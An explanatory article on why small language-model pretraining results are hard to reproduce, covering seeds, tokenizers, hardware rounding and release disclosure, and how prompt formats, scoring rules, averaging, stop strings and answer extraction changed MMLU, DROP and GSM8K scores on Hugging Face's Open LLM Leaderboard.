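# Reproducing small language-model pretraining experiments: shared test software, released configurations and matching setups between labs

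## What it takes to reproduce a small pretraining run

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Pretraining is the first stage of building one, in which a training program feeds the model a very large body of text and adjusts it step by step so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. This produces a base model, which can continue a text but has not been trained to follow instructions. Researchers compare pretraining methods and datasets by training many small models, with roughly 10 million to 3 billion parameters, and publishing the scores. To reproduce such a study, another group follows the same recipe and tries to get the same scores. Groups often get different scores because the results depend on dozens of choices, and most papers record only some of them.

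### What a training run produces

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the raw text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. At every position in the text, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and each training step changes the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

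Researchers track training progress with the validation loss. They hold some text back from training and average the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to each correct next token in that text. A lower loss is better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in four would have a loss of ln 4, about 1.39, and a probability of one half would give about 0.69. During the run, the training program also saves copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, so researchers can test the model as it was at any of those points.

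A run also depends on chance. The parameters start from random values, and the training text usually comes in random order. A number called the seed determines both, so changing the seed changes the model and its test scores. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) trained one-billion-parameter models on 25 different datasets, with three seeds for each. For some datasets, the standard deviation in accuracy across seeds was as high as two percentage points. A one-point gap between two methods, each trained once, may therefore be due to chance alone.

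### Two ways of testing a base model

A benchmark is a set of questions with known answers. Since a base model only continues text, testers have to turn each question into text that the model can continue. The usual method for small models is log-likelihood scoring, which Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, set out formally. Take the question "What covers most of the Earth's surface?" with two candidate answers, "sand" and "salt water". The software appends each answer to the question, runs the whole string through the model, and reads off the probability of every answer token given everything before it. Then it adds the logarithms:

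$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x, y_0, \ldots, y_{i-1})$$

Here *x* is the question and the *y*'s are the tokens of the answer. The answer with the highest total counts as the model's choice. With invented probabilities:

| Answer | Token probabilities | Sum of logs | Sum divided by number of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| sand | 0.12 | −2.12 | −2.12 |
| salt water | 0.10, then 0.90 | −2.41 | −1.20 |

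When answers are scored by the plain sum of their token log-probabilities, the model picks "sand" and gets the question wrong. Each extra token can only lower the sum, so this rule favors short answers. Many testers compensate by dividing the sum by the answer's length, which can be done in several ways. After the division, the same model with the same probabilities gets the question right.

The example uses the cloze formulation (CF), where the prompt contains the question without its answer options. In the multiple-choice formulation (MCF), the prompt also lists "A. sand" and "B. salt water", and the software compares the probabilities of the letters A and B. Testers may also put solved examples before the question, which makes it a few-shot prompt ("5-shot" if there are five examples).

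In generative scoring, the model writes freely and software extracts an answer from the text. If the model writes "Oceans, about 71 percent of it," a program that searches for the words "salt water" marks the answer wrong. Biderman and colleagues regard this as the field's basic difficulty, because one correct answer has many wordings and the best automatic tools for recognizing equivalent wordings are themselves language models. Log-likelihood scoring avoids the problem by restricting the possible answers in advance.

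### Rerun, reproduction, replication

A rerun uses the same code, data and configuration (the file or list of settings that defines a run). In a reproduction, an independent group follows the same recipe and tries to get the same numbers. In a replication, an independent group tests whether the finding holds under a different setup. The setup includes every choice that can change a reported number.

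Computer scientists have not always used "reproduced" and "replicated" this way. Until May 2020, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) used the two words the other way round on the badges it awards to papers whose results other teams have confirmed. ACM explained in *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) that it swapped them to bring its usage closer to that of other sciences. Belz, Shimorina and colleagues compared six sets of definitions in *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021) and found them incompatible with one another.

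One case in that review shows why the distinction between reproducing and replicating a result matters. Rodrigues and colleagues rebuilt six programs from a 2018 competition on understanding arguments. One program matched its original score exactly, the other five scored within 0.036 of theirs, and the ranking was the same. When the researchers ran the same programs on a corrected version of the data, without the original's accidental clues, the scores dropped sharply. The competition's scores were reproducible, but the programs' apparent skill at understanding arguments did not replicate.

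Even a plain reproduction needs an agreed tolerance. Belz and colleagues collected 513 pairs of original and reproduced scores in language processing, mostly from systems older than today's language models, and only 77 pairs (15%) matched exactly. They report 14%, which is 77 out of the 549 pairs they started with. About three-fifths of the scores that differed were off by more than 1%. Four groups tried to reproduce the same paper and got similarly large deviations, but only one called its attempt a failure.

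### The layers of a setup

The parts of a pretraining study are, in sequence, the data and its order, the tokenizer, the architecture, the optimizer and its schedule, the batch size and hardware, the evaluation prompt, the scoring rule and the software version. Authors tend to omit some details of each.

Model releases usually leave out the information needed to rebuild the training corpus. Ul Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation of 41 base-model releases against 24 disclosure requirements in *What Carries Forward?*. Of these, 37 adequately reported the size of the data and three reported the mix of subject areas. Documentation that only names Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, leaves out which pages the developers kept and how they cleaned them. The order of the text is even easier to overlook. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out in *OPEN-1B* that ordinary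 data-loading software changes the order of the batches when the number of GPUs (the processors that do the training) changes.

Loss per token depends on the tokenizer. If the tokenizer cuts text into longer pieces, the model makes fewer and harder predictions, so its loss per token rises even though the model is no worse. Converting to bits per byte corrects for this by dividing the loss by the average number of bytes per token and by ln 2. A loss of 3.0 is 1.08 bits per byte at 4 bytes per token but 0.96 at 4.5 bytes per token, so the second model is clearly better. Papers that report only the loss per token omit the average bytes per token needed for this conversion.

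Architecture means the internal layout of the model, such as the number and width of its layers. Papers mostly give these figures but are less clear about what counts as a parameter. OPEN-1B has 1.61 billion parameters in total and 1.08 billion without its embeddings, the parameters that represent individual tokens. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on how performance changes with size, and 15 of them did not explain how parameters or training computation were counted.

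The optimizer is the rule that turns prediction errors into changes to the parameters. The learning rate sets how large the changes are, and the schedule varies it over the run. Authors often report the final settings but leave out the search that led to them and any runs they discarded. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) covers a related case, the descriptions published with base models that someone has trained further. In a random sample of about 200 such descriptions, 65% listed the training settings and 56% listed a seed. Three descriptions reported results from more than one run.

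Hardware affects a training run because computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A GPU splits long sums across thousands of parallel lanes, and different GPUs split them differently, so the same code with the same seed yields slightly different weights on another machine. These differences are often harmless. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) describes a 1.7-billion-parameter model run on two types of GPU with the same software and questions. The output differed in about 58% of the main test calls, but accuracy moved by at most 0.010 and all nine conclusions that the researchers rechecked stayed the same. Larger effects also occur. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites measurements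 on a 7-billion-parameter model in which GPU count, GPU generation and batch size (in training, the amount of text processed before each update) shifted accuracy by up to nine percentage points. Reporting on computation is thin too. In Ul Islam and Zaman's audit, two of 41 releases met the requirement on computation used for the final training run.

The evaluation prompt can affect the score more than everything described above. Biderman and colleagues tested GPT-NeoX-20B, a larger base model, on a set of school science questions. It got 72.4% right with the cloze formulation but 26.5%, about the rate of guessing, when the prompt listed the options with letters. Authors often describe their prompt by citing an earlier paper, which may not have released code.

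The details of the scoring rule that papers most often omit are the correction for answer length and the averaging method. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, differ by several points depending on whether one averages over questions or over subjects, and Biderman and colleagues note that papers often do not mention which. In a well-known case, three test programs gave the same model three different MMLU scores.

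Software versions are the easiest detail to leave unrecorded, because researchers rarely think of a library update as an experimental choice. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical notes on later-stage training, describes a result that changed between runs. The researchers suspected the seed, but the cause was an updated library. They now store the model revision, the versions of the serving and GPU software, and a fingerprint of the evaluation script with every result.

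### Open weights and open recipes

How much an outsider can check depends on what the developers publish. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) can be checked in three ways. A reader can recompute the statistics from the published results in minutes on an ordinary processor, or score the models again using the checkpoints and a GPU. A reader can also retrain the models from the corpus and configurations, which takes 10 to 11 hours per model on one GPU, plus some hours to tokenize the text.

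An open-weight release contains only the trained model, so it allows only rescoring. *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) puts the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families in this class because their developers generally keep back the exact pretraining data, the order of the samples and the full training state. Open-recipe releases, including OLMo, SmolLM, Marin and the older Pythia suite, add data, code and configurations. In Ul Islam and Zaman's scoring, open-weight releases met 5.2 of the 24 requirements on average and never more than 10, while the releases they class as open-source or reproducible averaged 16.1 and never fell below 14. They acknowledge that part of this gap is built in, since published data and code count toward both the classification and the score.

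None of the 14 releases labelled open source documented the mix of languages in its data to the required standard. Later versions of a model can also disclose less than earlier ones. The report on the first Llama named its data sources and gave their proportions, but no later Llama report has an equivalent list. Donaghy and colleagues object that, even when a published recipe is complete, rounding makes it impossible to prove that the published checkpoint came from it. For OPEN-1B, they fixed the order of every sum, the random numbers and the sequence of the data so that anyone can replay a single training step on a home computer and compare it bit for bit with the original. This made the computation somewhat slower.

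### Why researchers use small models

Computing costs vary widely between pretraining runs. Luo and colleagues estimate that repeating the training of the open-recipe SmolLM3-3B would cost about $719,000, while training their own two-billion-parameter model cost about $6,900. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models of 4 million parameters in under an hour each on a single GPU.

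Small runs take little enough compute to repeat, and some questions can't be answered without repetition. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) shows four runs that differ only in their seed, and the loss diverged in two of them. The researchers would have learned very little from one run per setting, so they trained 20 seeds for each and reported the share that failed.

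Small models also allow control that is rarely practical at full size. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) trained 32 models for about ten hours each, with four conditions for each of eight seeds, to study what a single training example does to a model. The researchers computed a digital fingerprint of the weights just before introducing the example. Within each seed, it was identical across all four conditions, so any later differences came from the experiment.

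The results then guide decisions about larger models. To measure how well this works, Magnusson and colleagues built *DataDecide*, training 1,050 models of 4 million to 1 billion parameters on 25 datasets, always with 100 training tokens per parameter. (That is five times the Chinchilla ratio, the roughly 20 tokens per parameter that Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 to make the best use of a fixed computing budget.) For every pair of datasets, they checked whether the one that did better with a small model also did better at one billion parameters. Models of around 150 million parameters picked the right dataset about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and used about 2% of the computation of the one-billion-parameter models. *DataDecide* stops at one billion parameters, and *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) argues more generally that small runs alone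 cannot establish whether their results carry over. Checking that requires training larger models.

Small models are harder to reproduce than large ones in one respect, because a smaller share of their possible training settings comes close to the best loss. Lourie and colleagues drew training settings at random and found that 7.9% came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A group that has to guess a missing learning rate is therefore more likely to get a loss far from the published one when the model is tiny.

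## MMLU in 2023: one benchmark, three scores for the same model

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU as a test of what models learn in pretraining. Its questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. Each subject comes with five solved examples, and most testers put all five before the question.

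In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of base models with up to 65 billion parameters. *LLaMA* (2023) reports that the largest, LLaMA-65B, answered 63.4% of MMLU questions correctly with five examples in the prompt. A few months later, the Open LLM Leaderboard, a popular public ranking that used different test code, showed a score about 15 points lower for the same model.

### The Open LLM Leaderboard

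Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, ran the leaderboard. According to its *Open LLM Leaderboard v1*, one of the company's teams had found it nearly impossible to reproduce and compare published results because developers released scores without the code behind them. The team decided to run every model through the same questions in the same order, using the LM Evaluation Harness, an open-source library from the nonprofit lab EleutherAI. More than two million people visited the leaderboard in ten months. Biderman and colleagues, who maintain the harness, saw some developers train their models to fit the leaderboard's prompt format, down to the separator characters in a particular version.

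Hugging Face closed the first version of the leaderboard in June 2024, and its *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive* holds about 7,260 rows of results. A second version used harder tests, including MMLU-Pro, a successor to MMLU. Some models moved by as many as 59 places, according to *Challenging Human-Level Models*. In March 2025 burtenshaw, a Hugging Face employee, declared the leaderboard "completed, retired, dead". Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* page puts the total since 2023 at more than 11,000 models.

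### How users noticed the gap

The complaint began in a forum thread, *Why MMLU is so much lower than the results reported*. One reply pointed out that Meta mentioned custom prompts for LLaMA but had not published them. Other users ran LLaMA through Stanford's test suite, HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), and got roughly the paper's score. Then the developer who had written the MMLU test for the LLaMA paper posted the prompt format.

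The developer also described a detail missing from the paper. When five examples and a long question exceeded the length the software accepts, Meta's code cut text from the beginning of the prompt, so the score depended slightly on the limit. Another user added that cutting from the end removes the question itself.

The gap changed which model came first. The leaderboard placed Falcon-40B, a newer model, above LLaMA-65B, and Analytics India Magazine reported that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had raised doubts about this ranking. Another researcher, Yao Fu, tested both models with separate code. In the thread *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, a user gave Fu's scores as about 63% for LLaMA-65B and 49% for Falcon-40B. A Hugging Face employee objected that Fu had let the models write their answers, whereas the original test compares probabilities.

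### Three prompts and three scoring rules

Hugging Face then ran three versions of the test on the same models and published the comparison in *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*. The versions were the benchmark authors' own code, HELM, and the EleutherAI harness as it stood in January 2023. All three labelled the answer options with letters and included five solved examples in the prompt.

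| | Benchmark authors' code | HELM | Harness, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening line | "The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about [subject]." | The same, with an extra space | None |
| Before the question | Nothing | "Question:" | "Question:" |
| Before the options | Nothing | Nothing | "Choices:" |
| Last line | "Answer:" | "Answer:" | "Answer:" |
| The model's answer | The most probable of the letters A, B, C and D | The most probable token in the whole vocabulary | The most probable full answer, letter plus text |

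A researcher who rebuilt the prompt from the 2020 paper alone would have ended up with yet another version. The paper's sample prompt shows the options as "(A) 75 (B) 76", while the paper's code uses "A." and "B." and puts each option on its own line.

Take an MMLU question about how glucose gets into muscle cells. The correct option is A. Suppose the model is inclined to answer in a sentence, so that the most probable token after "Answer:" is "The", with a probability of 0.30. The other probabilities are also invented:

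| Option | Letter | Rest of the answer, given the letter | Letter and text together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. via protein transporters called GLUT4 | 0.22 | 0.70 | 0.154 |
| B. only in the presence of insulin | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.096 |
| C. via hexokinase | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.162 |
| D. via monocarboxylic acid transporters | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.038 |

The benchmark authors' code compares the four letters, picks A and marks the question correct. HELM takes "The" as the answer and marks it wrong. The harness picks C, which is also wrong, because the text of C is short and the model loses little probability in spelling it out. (The harness adds logarithms instead of multiplying, which gives the same order.)

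This example follows Hugging Face's description of the harness, but in the first forum thread a harness developer said the old rule scored the text of the answer without the letter. That account seems to fit the scores better. Under Hugging Face's description, a model whose prompt contains "C. via hexokinase" will usually complete the line correctly after the token "C", so adding the text should change the result only in close cases such as the one above. A strong model would then score about the same under the harness as under the letter rule, but LLaMA-65B did not.

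### The scores

These are the percentages of correct answers for the eight models, in order of their score with the benchmark authors' code:

| Model | Authors' code | HELM | Harness, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0 | 47.1 | 37.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| RedPajama-INCITE-7B | 26.9 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
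| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

Falcon-40B ranks first under the harness and third under the other two implementations. The order changed because the harness lowered the scores of the strong models and raised those of the weak ones. One forum user had argued that the low scores were harmless because every model got the same prompt and the order would therefore stay the same. The best and worst models are 38 points apart with the original MMLU code and 19 with the harness.

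Scores from the original MMLU code and HELM differ by at most 2.4 points, even though HELM's rule is much stricter. With five examples in the prompt, these models evidently learn to reply with a letter. HELM's rule cannot raise a score by itself, because if the correct letter is the most probable token in the whole vocabulary, it is also the most probable of the four letters. Yet both Falcon models score higher under HELM, so those gains must come from the prompt wording or some other detail, such as the order of the five examples. Hugging Face mentions that order as a possible difference but did not investigate it.

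GPT-NeoX-20B scores close to chance when it has to answer with a letter, as it did on the school science questions mentioned earlier. Biderman and colleagues read the model's output and concluded that it was failing to follow the format. They also tested five models on MMLU without solved examples, once by letter and once by answer text. GPT-NeoX-20B got 24.5% by letter and 27.6% by text, while the stronger Mistral-7B got 58.6% by letter and 48.3% by text.

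The scoring rule may not explain the whole gap. In *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, a user reported that older versions of the harness split text into tokens in a way that disadvantaged LLaMA models, and that LLaMA-65B scored 63.7% with a later version. Around the same time, volunteers changed the harness's MMLU test to match the original. Hugging Face did not measure the two effects separately, and the user named a different harness version from the one in Hugging Face's comparison, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the 15-point gap. Hugging Face re-ran the LLaMA-based models with the corrected code and updated the leaderboard.

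Hugging Face pointed out that if a team reproduced LLaMA-65B perfectly and compared the model's harness score with the score Meta reported, the team would conclude that it had made a mistake in training.

### Averaging over questions or over subjects

After the software has marked every answer, someone still has to turn the results into one number. If subject *k* has *m* questions and the model gets *c* of them right, the two usual averages are

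$$\text{question average} = \frac{\sum_k c_k}{\sum_k m_k}, \qquad \text{subject average} = \frac{1}{57}\sum_k \frac{c_k}{m_k}$$

The subjects differ in size, and the smallest have 100 questions. In the subject average, one question from a 100-question subject counts for 1/5,700 of the score. In the question average it counts for 1/14,042, so its weight is about two and a half times as large in the subject average. (Even the total is uncertain on paper: Hendrycks and colleagues gave 14,079 test questions, but later studies that ran the whole test count 14,042.)

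Biderman and colleagues regard the question average as correct because the benchmark's original script uses it. The leaderboard used the subject average, but its instructions for reproducing the scores did not make this clear. A reader had to ask about it in thomwolf's *MMLU blog post discussion*, where an employee confirmed it. Even after the repair, the leaderboard followed the original scoring rule but not the original averaging.

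*Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences* (2026) gives both the question average and the subject average for six models with 0.6 to 9 billion parameters. The subject average is 1.1 to 2.1 points higher for all six, so the models do worse in the larger subjects. The gap is smaller than the "several" points that Biderman and colleagues mention, but it is enough to affect a close comparison. Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 1.7B nearly tie on the question average, at 58.23% and 58.25%, but Qwen3 leads by 0.7 points on the subject average.

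Averaging by question or by subject also changes what the score measures. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, analyzed the answers of 1,000 models from the leaderboard's archive, 869 of them distinct. The 19 science and mathematics subjects contain 3,153 questions, so they make up 22% of the question average but a third of the subject average. When they picked the top 50 models by overall score, they missed about 22% of the models that belonged in the top 50 for science and mathematics. They recommend reporting science and mathematics separately from the other subjects.

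The subject average also has a weakness, because it gives a subject with many faulty questions the same weight as one with few. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) reports errors in about 6.5% of all MMLU questions, but in over 57% of the virology questions. Statisticians are still working on better ways to combine the 57 subject scores, as in *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026).

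### Reordering the answer options

The order of the options should not matter to a model that knows the answer. In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) tested this on 11 models with the EleutherAI harness and the repaired letter rule. They shuffled the options in three subjects, after checking by hand for answers such as "both A and B" that stop making sense when the order changes. Yi-6B fell from 41.3% to 33.0% and from third place to ninth, while Llama-2-13B-chat gained six points. Based on the accuracies they list, 12 of the 55 pairs of models changed order.

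They measured the agreement between the two rankings as 0.564. They define the measure on a scale from 0 to 1, where 12 swaps would give 0.78, but the printed figure matches ordinary Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 to 1. The three subjects have only about 300 questions in total, so a score near 35% has a standard error of almost three points. Some of the swaps are probably noise, though Yi-6B's fall is harder to explain that way.

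In a second experiment, Alzahrani and colleagues used all of MMLU and moved the correct answer to the same letter in every question. With the normal order, Llama-2-7B scored 41.8%, the lowest of the 11 models. It scored 66.4% when the answer was always A, the highest of the 11, and 23.4% when the answer was always D. Real benchmarks don't put every correct answer at the same letter, so the experiment mainly shows how strongly a model can prefer one letter, and why a letter-based score can reflect that preference as well as knowledge.

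Small changes to the prompt, such as leaving out the subject or writing "Correct Answer:" at the end, hardly affected the ranking. This fits the 2023 scores, where the original MMLU code and HELM used slightly different prompts and produced nearly the same results.

Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues (2024), in *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy*, shuffled the answer options across all of MMLU and found that all ten models did worse, by 6% to 27% of their original score. That result is weaker than it sounds because they counted a question only if the model got it right in both the original and the shuffled order, so the new score could not exceed the old one. The differences between models are more informative. Llama-3-70B-Instruct fell from 80.3% to 75.3%, and Gemma-7B-Instruct from 51.7% to 38.0%.

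### Is there a best implementation?

Hugging Face considered choosing the version with the highest average score, reasoning that it brings out the most ability, and believed this was the benchmark authors' code. But in Hugging Face's table, HELM averages 42.6% and the authors' code 42.3%, so this criterion barely separates them. Hugging Face also objected that comparing only the probabilities of the four answer letters helps weak models by ruling out every other reply, and that many commercial models do not reveal those probabilities.

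Readers disagreed about the stricter rule. One defended HELM in thomwolf's thread, arguing that a test should not credit an answer the model would never give in a chat. Another considered HELM broken because models that answer in full sentences fail it regardless of what they know.

Alzahrani and colleagues recommend a compromise that lists the options but scores the text of each answer, dividing the score by the answer's length. They found that this reduced the models' preference for particular letters. They acknowledge that it does not make rankings fully stable. Apart from the length correction, the method is close to the rule the harness had just abandoned.

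Biderman and colleagues prioritize agreement on a test procedure over the procedure's merit. If the people who train models agree on a procedure, the harness uses it. Otherwise, its developers look to the official code or to what other testers do. They do this because trainers rarely change their methods to suit testers, and many publish scores for models that nobody else can run.

In May 2024, Mai and Liang of Stanford's HELM team argued for a single simple prompt in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*. They noted that Google's announcement of Gemini Ultra compared its score of 90.04%, obtained with an elaborate prompting method, with GPT-4's reported 5-shot score of 86.4%. Gemini Ultra's own 5-shot score was 83.7%. Mai and Liang tested 25 models with the same five examples per subject and asked each for a single letter. Sixteen of the 17 open-weight models scored within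 1.8 points of their developers' figures, and Mistral-7B scored 3.5 points below. All eight closed models scored 1.4 to 5.0 points lower than their developers had reported.

HELM's maintainers could not use the same prompt for every model, however. Anthropic's software rejected the standard format for Claude 2, and Claude 3 replied in sentences until they added an instruction to give only a letter. By then HELM also had two MMLU scores of its own, because another of its leaderboards, HELM Lite, used only five of the 57 subjects.

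The best scoring rule depends on the purpose. Anyone checking a reproduction of LLaMA-65B needs the rule Meta used. Letter scoring works poorly for comparing weak base models, because it can put them all near 25% and hide real differences. In the original MMLU experiments, GPT-3 models with 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters all scored between 24.9% and 26.0%. This is less of a problem with newer small models. Qwen3 1.7B gets 58% by letter, about what LLaMA-30B got in 2023.

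## DROP, GSM8K and MATH: how stopping rules, answer extraction and sampling change scores

Testers got three different scores for LLaMA-65B on MMLU, even though the model only has to choose from four options. On other benchmarks, the model has to write the answer itself. The test software then determines when the text ends, which part is the answer, and whether it is right. Between late 2023 and early 2025, users and staff of Hugging Face's leaderboard found faults at each of these steps in three benchmarks: DROP (questions about a paragraph), GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition mathematics).

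### From prompt to score

The model continues the prompt one token at a time, and a decoding rule determines which token comes next. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Sampling draws a token at random, and a setting called the temperature, *T*, first reshapes the probabilities:

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

If three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes them to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so the model picks the most probable token more often. As the temperature approaches 0, sampling becomes greedy decoding, which is why testers often call greedy decoding "temperature 0". Many testers also set top_p, which keeps only the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. In the example, at a temperature of 1, a top_p of 0.9 removes the third token and raises the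 other two to 0.67 and 0.33.

A base model that has just answered a question often goes on to invent the next one, because the solved examples in the prompt follow that pattern. Testers therefore also set a length limit and one or more stop strings, and the software ends the text as soon as the model generates one of those strings. In the LM Evaluation Harness, the temperature, length limit and stop strings share one field of each test's settings file, as the *Task Configuration Reference* explains.

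Next, the software extracts the answer, usually with a regular expression (a search pattern such as "The answer is" followed by a number). It normalizes the answer, for example by removing punctuation and putting numbers into one format, and compares it with the reference answer.

If the tester has saved the model's raw text, anyone can fix a mistake in extraction, normalization or comparison by repeating those steps, which takes minutes on an ordinary computer. A wrong stop string or temperature changes the text itself, so fully correcting the mistake requires running the model again.

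### DROP: a correct answer that did not match

DROP asks a model to find facts in a paragraph and then count, sort or calculate with them. Its main score, F1, compares the words in the model's answer with the words in the reference. If *P* is the share of the model's words that appear in the reference and *R* the share of the reference's words that appear in the model's answer, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

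Hugging Face added DROP to its leaderboard in late 2023, and most models scored below 10 out of 100. The company had expected models that did well on the leaderboard's older benchmarks to do well on DROP too, but only a few did. Three weeks later, Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard* post on DROP traced the low scores to the normalization and the stop string.

In one example the reference answer was 10. The model wrote "10", two line breaks, and then "Passage: The 2011 census recorded a population of 1,001,360". The normalization went like this:

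| Step | Start of the model's text | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Split at spaces and hyphens | "10", line breaks and "Passage:" as one piece | 10 |
| Remove punctuation | "10", line breaks and "Passage" as one piece | 10 |
| Convert numbers to decimals | Unchanged, because the piece is not a number | 10.0 |
| Tidy the remaining spacing | 10 passage | 10.0 |

The software then compared "10" with "10.0" and found no match. Any number followed by a line break instead of a space failed in the same way.

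Fixing the conversion would not have been enough. After normalization the model's text contained seven different words, so even with a match *P* would have been 1/7 and F1 only 0.25. The extra words appeared because the stop string was a full stop. A model that had learned the pattern of the solved examples wrote its answer, began an invented next passage, and stopped only at the end of that passage's first sentence, so models that followed the pattern better lost more points.

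Stopping at the full stop also made decimal answers impossible, because a model writing 12.25 was cut off at 12. Analysts from Zeno, a tool for inspecting model output, found no correct decimal answers in the results of five models.

Hugging Face tried a simple fix, cutting the saved texts at the first line break and scoring them again. The new scores correlated closely with the models' other results, which suggests that the text after the line break had caused most of the distortion in the ranking. But this could not restore the missing digits after the decimal points.

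Fixing the scores properly meant rerunning the models. The leaderboard's full update had taken eight years of GPU time, much of it for DROP. In 10% of cases, the reference answer was a decimal and the model's output began correctly but stopped at the decimal point. Of the other outputs, 40% ended in a number that the stop string might have cut short. Including normalization failures, Hugging Face estimated that it would have to rerun more than half of the examples.

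An investigation, with help from EleutherAI's developers, showed that their harness followed the official DROP code very strictly, so correcting the test meant designing a new version. Hugging Face removed DROP from the leaderboard until someone did so. Other libraries still offer the benchmark, including Inspect Evals' *DROP*, which puts three solved examples in the prompt by default.

### GSM8K: a colon in the middle of the reasoning

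Hugging Face added GSM8K in the same update. The 1,319 test questions in GSM8K need several steps of arithmetic, and the solutions give the final number after four hash marks. The leaderboard's version of the harness stopped generation at "Question", "Question:" or a bare colon.

A user gave an example of this in the forum thread *Question about "until token" of huggingface inference method*. The problem asks for the average of three typing speeds. The model worked out the missing speed and wrote "To find the average, we add the three speeds and divide by 3:", where the software cut it off. The full text went on to the right answer, 52, but the software marked the question wrong.

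Models that explain their work in full sentences use many colons. ArkaAbacus, in *GSM8K Evaluation has a serious bug/oversight*, reported that removing the colon from the list raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct from 85.8% to 90.9% and Smaug-Llama-3-70B from 67.8% to 88.9%. (Smaug comes from Abacus.AI, the poster's company, so the poster had an interest in the higher number.)

Hugging Face knew about the fault and kept it. Its staff had frozen the test code a year earlier so that every model would face the same setup and anyone could reproduce a score exactly. They also lacked the computing power to rerun more than 6,000 models. One of them argued that the overall ranking should be fair because the frozen code helped models on some tasks and hurt them on others. That might hold for an average over several benchmarks, but it does not hold for GSM8K alone, where the colon lowered Llama's score by 5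 points and Smaug's by 21. Removing the colon narrowed the gap between the two models from 18 points to 2.

No stop string works for every model. Hugging Face proposed fixing DROP by stopping at a line break, which suits a base model that gives a short answer and then starts a new line. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) tested Qwen3.6, which writes out its reasoning before answering, on cybersecurity questions whose published code stops at a line break. The first line break came before any answer, so the software received empty text every time and the model scored 0.0%. Without the stop string, it scored 85.9%.

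### Finding the answer in the text

Even when the text is complete, extraction rules can pick different numbers from it as the answer. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) isolates this effect by applying three rules to the same saved set of Qwen3-8B answers to all of GSM8K. Taking the last number in the text gave a score of 90.37%, and taking the number after the four hash marks gave 87.87%. A looser rule, which looked for certain phrases and equals signs, gave 54.59%.

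The LM Evaluation Harness offers two rules for extracting GSM8K answers, a strict rule and a last-number rule, and they make different mistakes. In one common version, the strict rule accepts only a number after "The answer is", so it rejects many correct solutions that end differently. The last-number rule finds most of those, but it can also pick up an intermediate result or an unrelated number and mark a correct solution wrong. *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* (2026) compared both rules on the same outputs while testing two ways of compressing a model's KV cache. One method had an advantage under the strict rule, but it depended on the choice of rule, so the paper could not count it as a firm result.

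Test libraries also prompt for answers in different formats, so their extraction rules are hard to interchange. The *GSM8K* prompt in Inspect Evals requires a last line that begins with "ANSWER:", while EvalScope's prompt requires the final answer inside LaTeX's "boxed" command.

Small models can have much more trouble with such instructions than large ones. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports how often a regular expression found no answer in a model's reply to MMLU's multiple-choice questions. Among three EuroLLM models, extraction failed on 94.1% of the replies from the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 1.2% from the 9-billion one and 0.4% from the 22-billion one. A score for the smallest model would mostly reflect its formatting. Size alone does not explain the failures, since extraction failed on only 2.3% of the replies from Gemma-3 with one billion parameters.

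### MATH: a new checker for 3,751 models

Answers in MATH can be fractions, intervals, sets or matrices, so comparing strings is not enough. The second version of the leaderboard used the 1,324 hardest problems, with five solved examples in the prompt. A model had to end its response with "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." The software passed the answer to SymPy, a program for symbolic algebra, and compared the result with the reference.

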